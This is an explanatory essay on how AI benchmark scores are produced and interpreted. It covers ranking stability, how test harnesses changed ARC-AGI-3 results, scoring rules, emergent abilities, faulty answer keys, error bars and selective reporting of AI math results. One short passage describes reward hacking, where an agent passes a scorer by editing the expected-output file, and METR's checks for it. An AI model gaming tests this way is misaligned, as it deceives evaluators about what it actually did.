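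Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how levels can shift while the order survives. Give each picture a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill *s*, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on it is

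accuracy = Φ( (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

If σ is 0.75, two classifiers with skills of 1 and 0.5 score 79% and 66% on a test with an average difficulty of 0. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 66% and 50%. The scores change a great deal, but the more skilled classifier always scores higher.

That guarantee assumes that a single number can describe each classifier and that the same pictures are hard for all classifiers. Otherwise, a change in the mix of pictures could reverse the ranking. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation, but it indicates when to trust a ranking.

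Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a much more drastic change. They built a dataset of 1,000 categories that do not occur in ImageNet, using software to select pictures from a web crawl by their captions, without any human checking. They then trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch. The best design reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but all nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their relative improvements over AlexNet were also nearly the same.

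This partly answers the complaint that arbitrary categories steered the field, because researchers competing on ImageNot in the 2010s would probably have picked the same designs. But both collections require sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, so we cannot infer from the experiment what researchers would have found if they had worked on a different kind of problem. Salaudeen and Hardt also compared designs rather than the finished models that customers buy. They mention that in earlier work, rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older picture collections, and they warn against assuming that their result extends to benchmarks as measures of capability.

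Moritz Hardt bases his defence of benchmarks on these findings. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the usual criticisms, including narrow research goals, gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world, and writes, "All of this is true." He calls benchmarks the mistake that made machine learning. He thinks they worked because the field used them to decide which of two models was better, and rankings replicate surprisingly well even though scores do not.

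The defence succeeds against the charge that benchmarks measure nothing beyond themselves, but it doesn't address Wagstaff's objection. Someone can know that a mushroom classifier is the best available and still not know whether to eat the mushroom. The defence doesn't help the customer in India either, since a model can rank first on average and do poorly on the pictures she cares about. At most it justifies an ordinal scale for systems that do one kind of task.

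### What general-purpose models change

In 2021, research teams typically trained a language model further on each GLUE task before testing it on that task. People now give a single model contracts, proofs and photographs without training it specially for each. This weakens one part of the critique by Raji and colleagues, who wrote when generality was largely an ambition that benchmark builders attached to narrow systems. Current systems have a wide range of abilities, so a tester who tries to measure that range is at least trying to measure something that exists.

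The same change makes Hardt's defence harder to apply. Developers now train models on huge crawls of the internet, so a tester cannot know what a model has already seen. A weaker model may rank higher only because its training included more material like the test. Hardt compares such a model to a student who has crammed for the exam, and proposes giving every model the same practice material just before the test.

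Combining tasks creates a second difficulty. Suppose a benchmark ranks models on three tasks and averages the ranks. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, pushing A down to fourth place on that task. A's average becomes 2.0 while B's remains 1.67, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the top of popular multi-task benchmarks in the same way. He also describes a trade-off in which more diverse tasks make the ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Builders who add variety so that they can call a benchmark general therefore lose some of the stability that made ImageNet's rankings trustworthy.

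Choosing tasks is still a matter of judgement. The testing company Artificial Analysis bases its Intelligence Index on nine tests: three of knowledge work, two of coding, two of science and two it labels "general". Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists the multilingual test Global-MMLU-Lite among the additional evaluations outside the index. A company that wants a model for customers in Jakarta would do better to look at that test's results than at the index.

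Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, are more open about their reasons. Their benchmark is meant to measure "general agentic capabilities", roughly the ability to carry out tasks independently, and the best model scores 12%. They picked 11 fields in which they expect AI to earn the most money soon, such as chip design, finance and biology, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. They considered it a mistake to choose tasks by each industry's share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Their openness is an improvement on GLUE's survey of colleagues, because readers can see the principle and reject it. But the principle selects for valuable work, so an insurer cannot infer much from the result. The modest claim of Raji and colleagues (2021) about the word "general" applies here too.

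Progress in building models has not made this choice much easier. Lambert (2026) remarks in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a far clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

### Scoped tasks, test suites and audits

Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for concrete tasks with a known context, which is what the common task framework was designed for. For example, a benchmark for transcribing emergency calls in Glasgow would have a definite population of calls to sample from, and the emergency service could say which errors matter most.

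In *AI off the Rails*, a response to a talk by Bender, Martin (2022) sets a stricter standard. She considers a machine-learning result meaningless unless it helps answer a question that someone outside the field cares about. That standard would have ruled out some iris classifiers. It might also have ruled out ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, which few outsiders needed a program to distinguish, but the network designs that won on them proved useful for many other tasks.

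For questions about broader abilities, an appendix to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* describes several alternatives to a leaderboard. One is the *test suite*, whose builder decides which types of item to cover and writes enough of each. An ordinary benchmark instead keeps the proportions of its source data. If 2% of the sentences in a translation benchmark contain a negation, a system that gets all of them wrong loses only two points, even though translating "do not operate" as "operate" is a serious mistake. A test suite with 200 negated sentences would expose the problem.

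An *audit* balances the test across groups of people and reports each group's results separately. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in 2018 with commercial face-analysis systems and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, which the overall accuracy didn't reveal. In *error analysis*, testers look for patterns in the failures. They may find that a program for judging the tone of reviews fails mainly on sarcasm. In *counterfactual analysis*, they change one feature of an input, such as a reference to someone's religion, and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Testers can also remove parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes, or measure how much energy and memory the whole system uses.

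These methods describe one system in detail, but comparing many systems with them is slow. Raji and colleagues see this as an advantage, and point out that the original benchmarks were marks that surveyors cut into buildings to map a landscape rather than to rank anything. A hospital choosing between two systems still has to compare them, and it can do so on each type of item if both have been tested on the same suite. The suite's builder can also order the items by what makes them hard, such as the number of negations in a sentence, to find where each system begins to fail.

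## Running the test and scoring the answers

After choosing the tasks, the tester has to connect a model to them and decide what counts as success. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, with memory features that OpenAI had designed. It scored 70.3% with the standard software that the test's makers provide for every company's model, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

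### One model, two scores

The games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) take place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A model receives each grid as text and replies with a move.

A *harness* is the software, prompts, tools and budget that a tester uses to run a model. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 is deliberately plain. The model reasons privately before each move, but the harness keeps only its reply, so a model that discovers a rule has to include it in the reply or work it out again next time. In the version OpenAI examined in July 2026, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 grids.

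For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI researchers let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. They also replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, in which software summarises a long conversation instead of deleting the start of it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize now reports results from a "provider adapter" harness, which has similar features, alongside results from the standard harness.

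The harness also changed the effect of other settings for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.6% on the standard harness at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium to maximum, at a lower cost. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that it scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. These games may therefore require long deliberation only when a model doesn't retain what it has already worked out, though a tester who had only the standard results would conclude that they always require it.

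The harness can also change which model ranks first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score for each recent model, apparently the score with the adapter, and Faisal gives the standard scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

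Fable 5.2 scores 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but 2 points lower with the adapter. Rankings of general-purpose models may change with the harness, even though rankings of image classifiers held up on new test pictures.

### Which figure is the capability

The first argument for the standard figure is that it is fairer, because if every model runs with the same software, a difference in score reflects a difference between models. A custom harness may contain its designer's insight into the test. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested them on other games. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% without a harness to 97.1% with one. On another game it scored 0% both ways. Much of the 97.1% evidently came from the harness builders' knowledge of how to play that sort of game.

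One can also argue that deciding what to remember is part of learning, so the standard harness exposes a mistake when a model leaves the crucial rule out of its notes.

OpenAI replies that it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, and that any developer can switch them on, so they are not specific to puzzle games. It also trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so the standard harness tests them under conditions that are rare in normal use. The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position too, since human players do not forget their thoughts after every move.

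I̶n̶ practice, the 100% is the better estimate of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

The adapter gives the model no information about how a game works, and a system has any capability that it shows under ordinary, available conditions. The 70.3% measures only how well the model learns a game when it has to rely on its own notes. It isn't the score of "the model alone", because the standard harness also includes a prompt, a memory rule and a limit on moves, as every run of a model does.

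Scores can be compared over time only if the harness stays fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But the 7.8% came from the standard harness, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an eightfold rise in two months, but 37 of the 92 percentage points between the two reported scores came from changing the harness.

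The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. The foundation notes that outsiders first added step-by-step prompting to models, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. The foundation expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too.

### What the scoring rule adds

ARC-AGI-3 does not simply count solved games. If a typical successful human completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

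S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

The foundation squares the ratio of human actions to model actions because it thinks 50% would be too generous for a player who needs twice as many actions. A model that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops very quick play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.

The squaring makes a score like 70.3% hard to interpret. A model could get about that score by finishing every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline, since (1/1.19)² is about 0.7, or by matching the baseline on 70% of the games and scoring zero on the rest. Without the squaring, the first model would score 84% and the second would still score 70%.

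The human comparison also depends on the scoring rule. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the same formula.

Benchmarks also need a rule for scoring missing answers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks a task as incorrect when a model does not produce full output for it, so a technical failure can lower a score just as a failure to understand can.

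### Smooth progress that looks like a jump

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to *emergent abilities*, tasks on which small language models do no better than chance but larger ones suddenly do well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples. If abilities really appear without warning, nobody can predict from today's models what the next ones will be able to do.

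*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues instead that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, its chance of getting all ten right is *p*¹⁰.

| One step right | All ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
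| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If the tester gives credit only for a perfect result, a model that improves steadily from 50% to 70% accuracy on each step looks useless throughout, and a later improvement from 90% to 99% looks like a breakthrough.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they measured how far an answer was from the correct one, instead of whether it matched exactly, the sudden rise became a fairly smooth slope. They also found over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, under just two all-or-nothing metrics. In image-processing networks, they deliberately produced apparent jumps by choosing a harsh enough metric.

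*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) later found the same pattern in a test of reasoning in Korean. Of the 19 models it tested, those trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations scored near zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. Yet a simple regression fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step. It failed only at the last step, which in one part of the test was a simple division. The most likely explanation is that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

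Other results show that the metric cannot explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice tests with continuous measures, including the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Performance was still flat until the model's training loss (its error in predicting text) fell below a threshold, and then it improved. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting points. On an addition task, their scores fell into two clusters, even when the score was a continuous measure of each model's worst error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had acknowledged that some jumps might be real.

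A jump under an all-or-nothing metric is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model, but it may still be the right thing to report. A proof with one false step proves nothing, and a program that makes ten bank transfers has to get all ten right. To someone who needs such a program, the rise from 35% to 90% is real, and calling it a mirage would be misleading. Forecasters would do better to watch the accuracy of each step, which gives earlier notice. (METR, an evaluator that measures tasks by human working time, faces similar choices when it fits a trend.)

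The ten-step formula is also only a rough guide to real work. A model's success rate will be higher than *p*¹⁰ if it notices and corrects its mistakes, or if its mistakes cluster in a few hard problems and leave the others free of errors.

### When the answer key is wrong

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, was for years the usual measure of how much a language model knows. Gema and colleagues (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024) rechecked 5,700 of the questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, and others had several right answers or were too unclear to answer. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked were faulty.

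If the key were wrong on all of those questions, a model that knew everything would score about 93.5%. The real ceiling is somewhat higher, since a model can match the key on an unclear question. By 2025 leading models scored above 90%, so they were missing about as many questions as were faulty, and small differences between their scores meant very little. Gema and colleagues released their corrected questions as MMLU-Redux, but the original test no longer separates the best models.

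Wrong answer keys can also change how models rank. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. On the images with corrected labels, smaller networks sometimes beat larger ones, possibly because the larger ones had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes.

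Harder tests can have more errors in their answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions released in 2025, includes only questions that leading models had failed. This filter kept out easy questions, but it let through questions with wrong answers in the key, because a model that answered one correctly was marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research.

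### Correcting for guesses

On a test with four options per question, blind guessing gives 25%. Suppose a model knows a share *c* of the answers and guesses evenly among *k* options on the rest. Its expected score is *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*, and solving for *c* gives

*c* = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

On a test with four options per question, correcting for guessing lowers a score of 60% to 47% and a score of 40% to 20%. A model that looked 1.5 times as good as another now looks 2.3 times as good, although their order is the same.

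Correcting for guessing can change the order of the models if they may leave questions blank. The corrected score subtracts the number of wrong answers, divided by *k* − 1, from the number of right answers, where *k* is the number of options per question. On 100 four-option questions, a model with 60 right and 40 wrong gets 46.7, while one with 55 right, 5 wrong and 40 blank gets 53.3. Whether the second model should rank higher depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

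The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question will score 50%, which the formula turns into 33%, even though it doesn't know any answer for certain. A model that falls for well-designed wrong options can score below 25%, which the formula turns into a negative number.

Test builders can avoid much of this by making lucky success rare. ARC-AGI-3's designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They exempted the opening levels, which teach the player how the game works, and gave those levels little weight. In one public game, random play beats the first level once in 355 attempts.

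### Error bars

Even with a perfect key, the score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, the standard error of its score on *n* independent questions is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A score of 60% has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points on a test with 100 questions and 1.5 points on a test with 1,000. An approximate 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from 50% to 70% with 100 questions and from 57% to 63% with 1,000. Using ten times as many questions makes the interval only about three times narrower.

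A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score if both answer the same questions. Suppose they score 60% and 57% on 1,000 questions. If we treat their answers as separate samples, the 3-point gap is 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck. But if the models disagree on only 90 questions, and the better one is right on 60 of those, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.9 points, which makes the gap more than three standard errors.

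Related questions have the opposite effect. If ten questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions. With *m* questions in each group and a correlation ρ between results within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For 1,000 questions in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the test is only as precise as one with 270 independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that accounting for such groups more than triples the standard error on some popular tests.

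The levels of a game in ARC-AGI-3 are related because later ones build on earlier ones. The set used for commercial models has 55 games. Treating each game as one item gives GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% a standard error of at most 6.2 points. The gap of about 30 points between its scores on the two harnesses is far too large to be due to chance. Its 11-point deficit to Fable 5.2 on the standard harness is less certain. That deficit could be as little as 1.4 standard errors, although comparing the two models game by game might give stronger evidence of a difference.

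ARC Prize publishes the result of a single run rather than an average of several. That leaves some noise in the score, but it also prevents anyone from repeating a test and keeping the best result. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be about three points too high on average. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. TNW quotes them in its report on five scores that changed in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publication. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gives a more innocent explanation, that the model version, harness and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. He suggests that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

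## What one success or one failure shows

If the harness is sound and the answer key is correct, a tester can be confident that a system got an item right or wrong. But a claim about a capability covers many items. "This model can multiply three-digit numbers" covers 810,000 pairs of numbers, and a correct answer of 217,916 for 347 × 628 confirms the claim for only one of them.

Burden points out that the number of test items needed for the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of features that vary between items. If a word problem has three features with ten settings each, there are 1,000 kinds of problem, and with six features there are a million. He also asks what we should say of the chess computer Deep Blue if it could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur. Someone who saw only one of those games would badly misjudge the computer.

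It isn't clear which cases to count for an ability as broad as reasoning. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) follows Cronbach and Meehl in defining such an ability by its relations to other things. Reasoning is then a pattern that links narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, with neighbouring abilities such as memory. On that view, no result on a single task could establish that a model reasons.

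A single result can still change a reasonable person's opinion, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × P(result | has the capability) / P(result | lacks it)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. A right answer is strong evidence of a capability only if a system without the capability would rarely give it.

### Explaining a success

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can solve competition problems of a certain difficulty. If it can, it gets 90% of new ones right, and if it can't, it gets 5% right by luck. The model solves one new problem at the first attempt. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18, so the probability that the model has the ability rises from 50% to about 95%.

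That is a large shift for one problem, and it depends on ruling out other explanations for the right answer. The model may have memorised the answer or guessed it. The tester may be looking at the best of many attempts, or the prompt may have given away the difficult step. The table uses invented but plausible figures to show how each possibility changes the strength of the same right answer as evidence.

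| Circumstances | Chance of success if capable | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problem, one attempt | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% |
| Four options to choose from | 90% | 25% | 3.6 | 78% |
| 30% chance that the model memorised the answer | 93% | 34% | 2.8 | 74% |
| Best of ten attempts | nearly 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| Strong hint in the prompt | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |

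AI systems that act on a computer can also succeed by cheating. In a *reward hack*, the system satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, for example by editing the file that holds the expected output. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a routine check in which software flags suspicious runs and several people review them before the score is final.

### Explaining a failure

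A model can fail at a task it is able to do. The prompt may be poor, a tool may be missing, or the model may refuse the request. It may also give the right answer in a format that the scoring program can't read, or reach its output limit before it finishes.

Suppose the same model gets the new problem wrong. If the tester knows that nothing interfered, a capable model fails 10% of the time and an incapable one 95%, so the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 10%. If there is a 40% chance that something in the setup would have made any model fail, those failure rates rise to 46% and 97%, and the probability falls only to 32%.

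Asking more questions doesn't help if the same fault affects all of them. Ten failures in a row under that setup leave the probability that the model has the ability at about 35%, slightly higher than after one failure, because a model without the ability would probably have had a lucky success by then. The tester learns more by looking for the fault. METR first tries each model on a small separate set of tasks, where it picks suitable software and fixes spurious failures. After the main test, it checks whether the model had enough budget.

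### Performance and competence

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to ask whether a failure reflects a missing ability or an unsuitable test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies their approach to machines. He uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance and *competence*, which is what a system knows. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

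Babies who drop their toys may not know that things fall, or they may have poor control of their hands, so psychologists designed a test that requires only looking. Infants stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do know that things fall.

The same approach can help show that a failure reflects a missing ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts can't form the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This is stronger evidence than a failure to speak would have been, because the researchers had ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation.

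Firestone reviews similar experiments on image-recognition networks. Some networks, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". When Firestone and a colleague showed the same pictures to people with a short list of labels, people chose the network's label more often than chance would predict, so these mistakes don't prove that the networks see nothing the way people do. Another group processed pictures with a model of the human retina before giving them to an image-recognition network. Alterations that still fooled the network tended to fool people too.

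One of Firestone's examples is less convincing. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, but after training on pictures whose texture doesn't indicate the category, they classify by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could already use shape but didn't need to. But retraining produces a different network, so the experiment shows what that kind of network can learn, whereas the infants in the floating-object test already had their knowledge.

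Some machine failures also persist when the test is fair. In one study, nine networks learned to judge whether two shapes were touching but stayed at or near chance when judging whether the shapes were the same. Firestone considers this a real difference from human vision, since neither poor visual acuity nor an awkward choice of labels can explain it. The distinction between real failures and unfair tests is useful to testers as long as each proposed excuse leads to a new test. Otherwise, someone could use it to explain away any failure.

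### Counting the attempts

Selective reporting can make a rare success look typical. If a system has a 2% chance of success on each independent try, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A company that publishes only its successes will therefore usually have one to publish after 100 tries, and readers cannot tell from it whether the success rate is 2% or 90%.

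In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten selected results, each of which settled or substantially advanced a long-standing open problem. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000 but had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated an unconfirmed rumour of about 500 attempts, which would make the success rate 2%.

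The October release included the number of problems OpenAI had given the model, so its success rate can be estimated. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that there were about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI grouped the papers into 372 sets of results. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. That gives about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems.

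From these figures, a mathematician whose own open problem resembles the 4,000 can expect some progress about one time in 11 and a full solution about one time in 17. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. If the failed attempts took as long, each result required about 32 hours, including the failures.

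What a success shows also depends on the number of tries per problem. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Most were therefore not the best of many attempts at the same problem.

The 372 results are impressive even if, as rumoured, the system solved only 2% of the problems it tried. Selecting the successes creates an illusion of ability when luck alone can produce them, as on a multiple-choice test, but random guessing won't prove an open conjecture. A correct proof of a new, hard theorem shows that the system can produce one, whatever happened on the other problems. Leech and colleagues report that for 42% of the October results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs, and 14 others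 needed repairs.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof" and offers a fixed set of open problems as the missing "denominator". The set has to be fixed in advance because a developer could raise its success rate by posing easier problems. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The lower figure doesn't show that the model had become worse unless we know how the two sets of problems compare in difficulty.

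An outside group can also choose the problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on all ten problems of a challenge written by specialists. This removed the selection issue, but ten problems is a small sample. If a model solved five, its success rate on problems of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

### Runs without a failure

A system that has never failed in testing may still fail quite often. If its failure rate is *f*, its chance of getting *n* independent items right in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

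*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At 95% confidence, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%, and 20 successes in a row rule out only rates above 14%, about one failure in seven. For longer runs of *n* successes, the limit is close to 3/*n*, so 100 successes bring it down to 3% and 300 to 1%. To show that a system fails less than once in a thousand times, a tester needs about 3,000 items without an error.

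The same arithmetic applies to failures. After 20 failures in a row, the success rate could still be 14%, even if the prompt, tools and budget were ideal. So a single failure, or even a modest number of them, doesn't prove that a system can't do something.

METR faces this problem when it estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. It reports horizons for success rates of 50% and 80% but not 99%. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and one or two broken tasks could change the result substantially.

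### Half of the tasks or half of the time

The formulas for repeated tries assume that each attempt is independent of the others, but a system's attempts at the same task can be far from independent. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it solved about a third every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

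METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, the model would succeed on all six runs for about one task in 64, and fail all six for about as many. So chance can't explain a pattern in which the model always succeeds or always fails on two thirds of the tasks. Some feature of the tasks other than their length must explain it.

One success on such a task is therefore good evidence about that task and weaker evidence about others of the same length. Suppose the model always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. If it solves a randomly chosen task once, it has an 83% chance of solving that task again, but still a 50% chance of solving another randomly chosen task.

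Retrying also helps less than the selection formula predicts. If each try independently had a 50% chance of success, a model would succeed at least once in six tries 98% of the time. In this example it would do so on only 66% of the tasks, because it would fail a third of them however often it tried. A company that runs an agent overnight and keeps the best of six attempts should expect the lower figure.

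### Errors on easy items

Failure on a very hard problem is weak evidence of low ability, because even a good system would often fail. An error on an easy problem is more informative. Suppose one hypothesis is that a system gets 1 in 1,000 simple sums wrong, and the other is that it gets 1 in 20 wrong. If the test itself is sound, a wrong answer on a single sum is 50 times as likely under the second hypothesis.

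A wrong answer to a simple sum is weak evidence of how often a chatbot fails unless the tester chose the sum beforehand. If people ask a chatbot for simple sums ten million times and it gets one in a million wrong, there will be about ten wrong answers to share online. These show that the error is possible, but to judge how common it is, readers need to know how many sums the chatbot was asked, just as they need to know how many proofs it attempted.

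Lexin Zhou and colleagues studied such errors systematically in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They ordered the items by features that make them hard for people, such as the number of carries in a sum. The models generally did better on the easier items. But even the larger and more heavily trained ones made some errors in every range of easy items, and people checking the answers couldn't be relied on to notice the errors in any of those ranges. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

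Some apparent errors on easy items come from faulty answer keys. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues cleaned 15 existing benchmarks to remove many of these errors. The leading models of the time still made mistakes on some elementary-school word problems. Newer models have since overtaken those tested in both studies, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Testing whether a system is reliable still requires including items that look too easy to be worth asking.

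An error on an easy item is evidence that a system is less reliable, but it doesn't show that the system will fail on harder items. What is easy for people may not be easy for a machine, as with the imaginary Deep Blue that loses to an amateur. A model may prove a theorem and still miscount the letters in a word, so a user who needs both should test it on both.

### Using the whole pattern of results

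When a failure has several possible causes, other results can help separate them. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turn this idea into a statistical method. In their example, an agent in a simulated world has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. To succeed, it has to understand that the reward still exists when out of sight (*object permanence*), remember which wall hides it, and find its way there. If it fails, any of the three abilities may be missing. But if it does well on other tasks that require difficult navigation or a good memory, the most likely cause is a lack of object permanence.

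The method starts with a *measurement layout*, a diagram of how the features of each task combine with the system's abilities to produce success or failure. For a simple task of finding a visible reward, leaving out noise and any preference for turning left or right, the layout amounts to

P(success) = σ(*N* − *d*) · σ(*V* − *s*)

Here *N* is the agent's navigation ability and *d* is how hard the reward is to reach. *V* is the agent's visual ability and *s* is how hard the reward is to see. The S-shaped function σ turns each difference into a probability. If navigation exceeds the demand by 2 units and vision falls short by 1, the two probabilities are 88% and 27%, and the chance of success is 24%. The layout multiplies the probabilities because good navigation is no use to an agent that can't see the reward. Where one ability can make up for another, it adds them instead.

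A computer then estimates *N* and *V* from the results. It starts with no strong assumption about either and finds the values that make the observed successes and failures likely, with a margin of uncertainty for each. Unlike in many statistical methods from psychology, the estimates for one agent don't depend on how other agents did.

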